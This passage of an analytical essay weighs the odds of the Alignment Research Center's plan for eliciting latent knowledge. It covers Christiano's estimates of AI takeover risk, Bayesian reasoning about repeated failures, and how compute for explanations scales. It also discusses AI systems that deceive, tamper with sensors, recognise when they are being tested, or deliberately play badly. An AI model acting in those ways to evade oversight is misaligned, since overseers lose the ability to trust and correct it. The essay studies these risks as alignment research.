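| 2023 | Christiano, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | "Crazily ambitious", with "a reasonable chance of being impossible" | This strategy works |
| 2025 | Matolcsi, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* | "Skeptical"; ARC had "close to nothing" so far | People will find a solution in time |
| June 2026 | Friedl and colleagues | No strategy that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent | Training on behaviour is enough |
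| 2026 | Mike, of the Alignment Research Center | If ARC keeps failing to find good simple examples of structure, that "will be a huge red flag" | This strategy works |
| 2026 | Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* | "Very likely" that good explanations of networks exist | An assumption behind this strategy |
| 2026 | The same | "Less than 50-50" that finding them is not much harder than training | An assumption behind this strategy |
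| 2026 | The same | About 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete | People will find a solution in time |
| 2026 | The same | 20–30% that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | Something short of the worst case is enough |

### Have the odds changed?

The numbers in the table don't show a trend, since Christiano could have held both views at the same time. The 20% from 2022 concerns a mathematical claim about mechanisms in general, with no deadline. The 10% from 2026 is the chance that one organisation finishes a project in time.

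The 10% also covers more than finding explanations. ARC's most ambitious goals, as Christiano defines them in *Returning to ARC*, require methods that explain trained models automatically and efficiently. These methods also have to work on models trained on real-world data and produce estimates that answer questions sampling can't. If the chance that explanations can be found efficiently enough is below 50%, an overall chance of 10% implies a chance of more than 20% of meeting the remaining requirements.

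He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of success would lower the risk from 20% to 18% if success removed the whole risk and were impossible without this work. His estimated reduction is smaller, presumably because success would remove only part of the risk and someone might succeed later anyway. He still considers the work an exceptional opportunity, so someone can recommend joining ARC without expecting it to succeed.

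His statements on the narrower question of finding explanations have been fairly steady. In 2022 he already considered this the natural candidate for the plan's main risk. In 2023 he said that if the project failed, the most likely reason was that what ARC wanted from explanations was "either incoherent or intractably difficult". His 2026 odds of "less than 50-50" are consistent with both earlier statements.

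The timetable has slipped, though. In December 2022 Christiano expected significant progress on defining and checking explanations within six months, but in 2026 ARC still had no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate. People could disagree about whether ARC made "significant progress", because the phrase is vague. Still, the delay is a reason to lower the odds of finding a solution in time, though it is much weaker evidence about whether one exists.

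ARC has generally been more confident that explanations would be useful than that it could get them. The reader who replied to the 2023 advertisement pointed out that ARC's paper on heuristic estimators discussed their uses in machine learning only in a brief final appendix. ARC called this a reasonable perception, but said it was fairly convinced that the estimators would help. Christiano is still convinced that explanations would transform alignment. Mike's doubts about anomaly detection suggest a substantial further risk that ARC could get explanations and still not solve ELK.

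### What it would mean for existing methods to break down

Christiano introduced the 20–30% figure as a guess. It confused a commenter, who asked how methods that already fail could keep working, since Christiano had also written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. Christiano replied under *Returning to ARC* that methods break down when developers can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He does not think existing systems will take over, and he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

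The other 70–80% covers cases where the methods could work in principle, but developers may still apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. If the methods break down, people might develop new ones or agree not to build AI they can't control. Christiano's overall probability of a takeover is similar to his 20–30% probability that the methods break down, but he says this is partly a coincidence.

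The commenter also doubted the estimate itself. They knew of no alignment technique in use that had a chance of working on much more capable systems. They thought recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, even though developers differed substantially in their approach to alignment and their investment in it. Christiano counted simple measures among the existing methods, such as adjusting training environments and having one AI monitor another. The commenter saw only a very weak case that unsystematic adjustments to training would be enough, but did not rule it out.

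### Do repeated failures suggest that no solution exists?

Nobody has found a worst-case solution to ELK since 2021. How much this should worry us depends on how likely people were to find one if it existed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a solution exists, and *f* the chance that the search would have found it. After the search fails, the probability that a solution exists is

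*p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*)

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a solution exists. If the search had a 20% chance of finding a solution if there was one, its failure lowers that probability to 44%. If it had an 80% chance, the probability falls to 17%.

The direct search was small. ARC had two researchers when it advertised for its early 2022 recruitment in *ARC is hiring*. In the summer of 2023, its theory team had three permanent members and up to three temporary ones, and worked mostly on heuristic arguments. Entrants to the 2022 contest had only weeks to work on the problem. This supports a low value of *f*, at least for strategies that need new mathematics.

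On the other side, many of the failures have a common cause. Penalties on length or time and several contest entries all struggled because imitating a human may be simpler or faster than translating an alien predictor. Repeated failures for the same reason are better evidence of an obstacle than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Because of the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, the failures also count more heavily against training on behaviour alone than against methods that use a model's internals.

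A plan's lack of known counterexamples should also count for less if parts of the plan are missing. Christiano could find no counterexamples to anomaly detection in 2022, but parts of that plan were missing at the time.

A strategy that was precise enough to test and survived years of attempts to break it would be strong evidence that a solution exists. A proof that no strategy can work, including strategies that use a model's internals and observe its training, would show that no solution exists. More failed proposals would do little to resolve the disagreement. Christiano thinks that if ARC's present plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, but that failure would rule out only one approach.

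### Can explanations be found as cheaply as models?

Christiano's main reason for hope is the history of mathematics. People working by hand have found thousands of interesting patterns and have reliably managed to explain them. Gradient descent now finds far more complex patterns, so perhaps it can also explain them, once researchers know how to set up the search. He calls this a bold hypothesis about how the effort needed to find and explain patterns grows.

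The same history also supports a less hopeful reading. A mathematician may notice a pattern in an afternoon that takes decades to explain. Mathematicians also choose which patterns to study, but ARC would have to explain whatever training produced.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Christiano also argued for compact explanations. A proof that GPT-4 has some simple behaviour would be much larger than the model's weights, and ARC hoped to reduce it to about the size of the model. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters behaves well on a trillion examples. An explanation with a trillion parameters is too small to treat every example as a special case, so it has to rely on what they have in common and should therefore also apply to new examples from the same source. This is a good reason to want compact explanations, but it doesn't show that finding them takes little compute.

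ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. In 2026 it said that explaining the models in AlgZoo, its collection of small test networks, would be a huge milestone. One commenter said the collection includes a 432-parameter model that ARC had only partly understood. The commenter claimed to have calculated the model's accuracy exactly from its weights but had not published the code. ARC's results on wide random networks aren't relevant to explaining trained networks, because random networks have learned nothing that needs explaining.

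Success on small models would be only a first step, because the same method could take too much computation on large ones. Suppose the number of operations needed to explain a model is the number used to train it, raised to the power 1.2 (an invented exponent). A toy model trained with a million operations would take about 16 million to explain, which any laptop could manage. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 160,000 times as much computation to explain as to train. ARC is prepared to give up on a method that scales worse than training does.

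Chess programs would make a good intermediate test. ARC expects them to be about as hard to explain as language models, but to raise fewer problems about unknown inputs. An explanation of two programs should predict how often one beats the other from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. It should also show when a program is deliberately playing badly. ARC's method doesn't require a human to understand the explanation, so the explanation would not teach a person the rules of chess.

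Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how the compute needed to explain a model grows with the model's size. If it grew no faster than training compute across several sizes and kinds of trained network, that would support ARC's plan. If it still grew faster after years of improvement in the methods, the plan would probably be impractical, even if every network has an explanation.

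### If even correct labels are not enough

If a predictor makes tampering and success impossible to tell apart efficiently, no practical network could learn to report the difference, even from correct labels. Christiano argued that every approach to ELK might then fail, but people can still disagree about whether such a case counts against ELK itself.

It is unclear whether any such case exists. In a comment on ARC's plan for anomaly detection, Christiano gave an example that looks hard but isn't. The *determinant* of a square grid of numbers is a single number calculated from all of its entries. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it is *ad* − *bc*. In a large grid made up mostly of zeros, the determinant can be zero in two different ways:

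- **The positions of the zeros force it.** With rows (0, 0) and (4, 6), it is zero whatever the other entries are.
- **The terms happen to cancel.** With rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), it is 12 − 12.

We can tell which has happened by leaving the zeros where they are, replacing the other entries with random numbers and recalculating the determinant. It stays zero in the first case but almost certainly doesn't in the second. For example, rows (2, 5) and (4, 7) give 14 − 20 = −6.

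Scrambled programs are harder. If a program outputs yes whenever *A* or *B* is true, a cryptographer could scramble it so that only someone with the key can tell which of the two was responsible. Christiano noted that the scrambled program must already contain the key in some form, so he wondered whether telling two mechanisms apart ever takes a longer description than the program that contains them.

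He puts 20% on a formal principle strong enough to rule out tampering. The other 80% includes cases where a principle is true but too weak to rule out tampering, and cases where tampering is detectable for some other reason, so it isn't the probability that indistinguishable tampering exists.

If such tampering turned up, ARC could decline to count it, arguing that the model doesn't know the difference either, but the vault's owner would be no safer.

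A proof that two clearly different mechanisms are indistinguishable would show that the danger is possible in principle. Experiments could then show how often training produces it. Neither result would settle whether such a case counts as a failure of ELK, so people who say ELK is solvable should specify in advance whether their claim includes such cases.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

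Many researchers work on methods that only have to succeed on the models people actually build. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) searched language models' internal activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. The method used no labels, so it had no human answers to imitate, and it often recovered correct answers even when a prompt led the model to give wrong ones. If real models usually store truth this accessibly, we may never need a strategy that handles every conceivable predictor. Christiano's guess that existing methods have a 70–80% chance of not breaking down also gives this view some support. In 2023 he described two kinds of evidence that might make him comfortable deploying a human-level AI. Developers could test it in dangerous situations that it can't tell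 from real ones, even after being trained to do so. They could also try to produce deception in the laboratory, under conditions that favour it, and show that they understand how to fix it. He expected the first test to stop working once an AI is capable enough to recognise that it is being tested.

The PyINE paper of October 2026 argues that much work on elicitation does not test true worst cases. The experiments on "quirky" models, for example, included no predictor with concepts that people lack. Competition is another reason to keep the higher standard. A contributor to the discussion of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest thought that restricting a predictor to human concepts might work in practice if it reduced performance only slightly and developers coordinated. Otherwise, someone who skipped the restriction could build a better predictor, and ARC wanted a solution that avoids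 this risk. Harder experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could hide facts from the people who train and evaluate a model, keep a reliable record of those facts, and let an opponent choose the training conditions most likely to produce a dishonest reporter. If simple methods kept succeeding as models became more capable, the case for relying on them would be much stronger. They could still fail on the next model, and ARC's standard is meant to cover that possibility.
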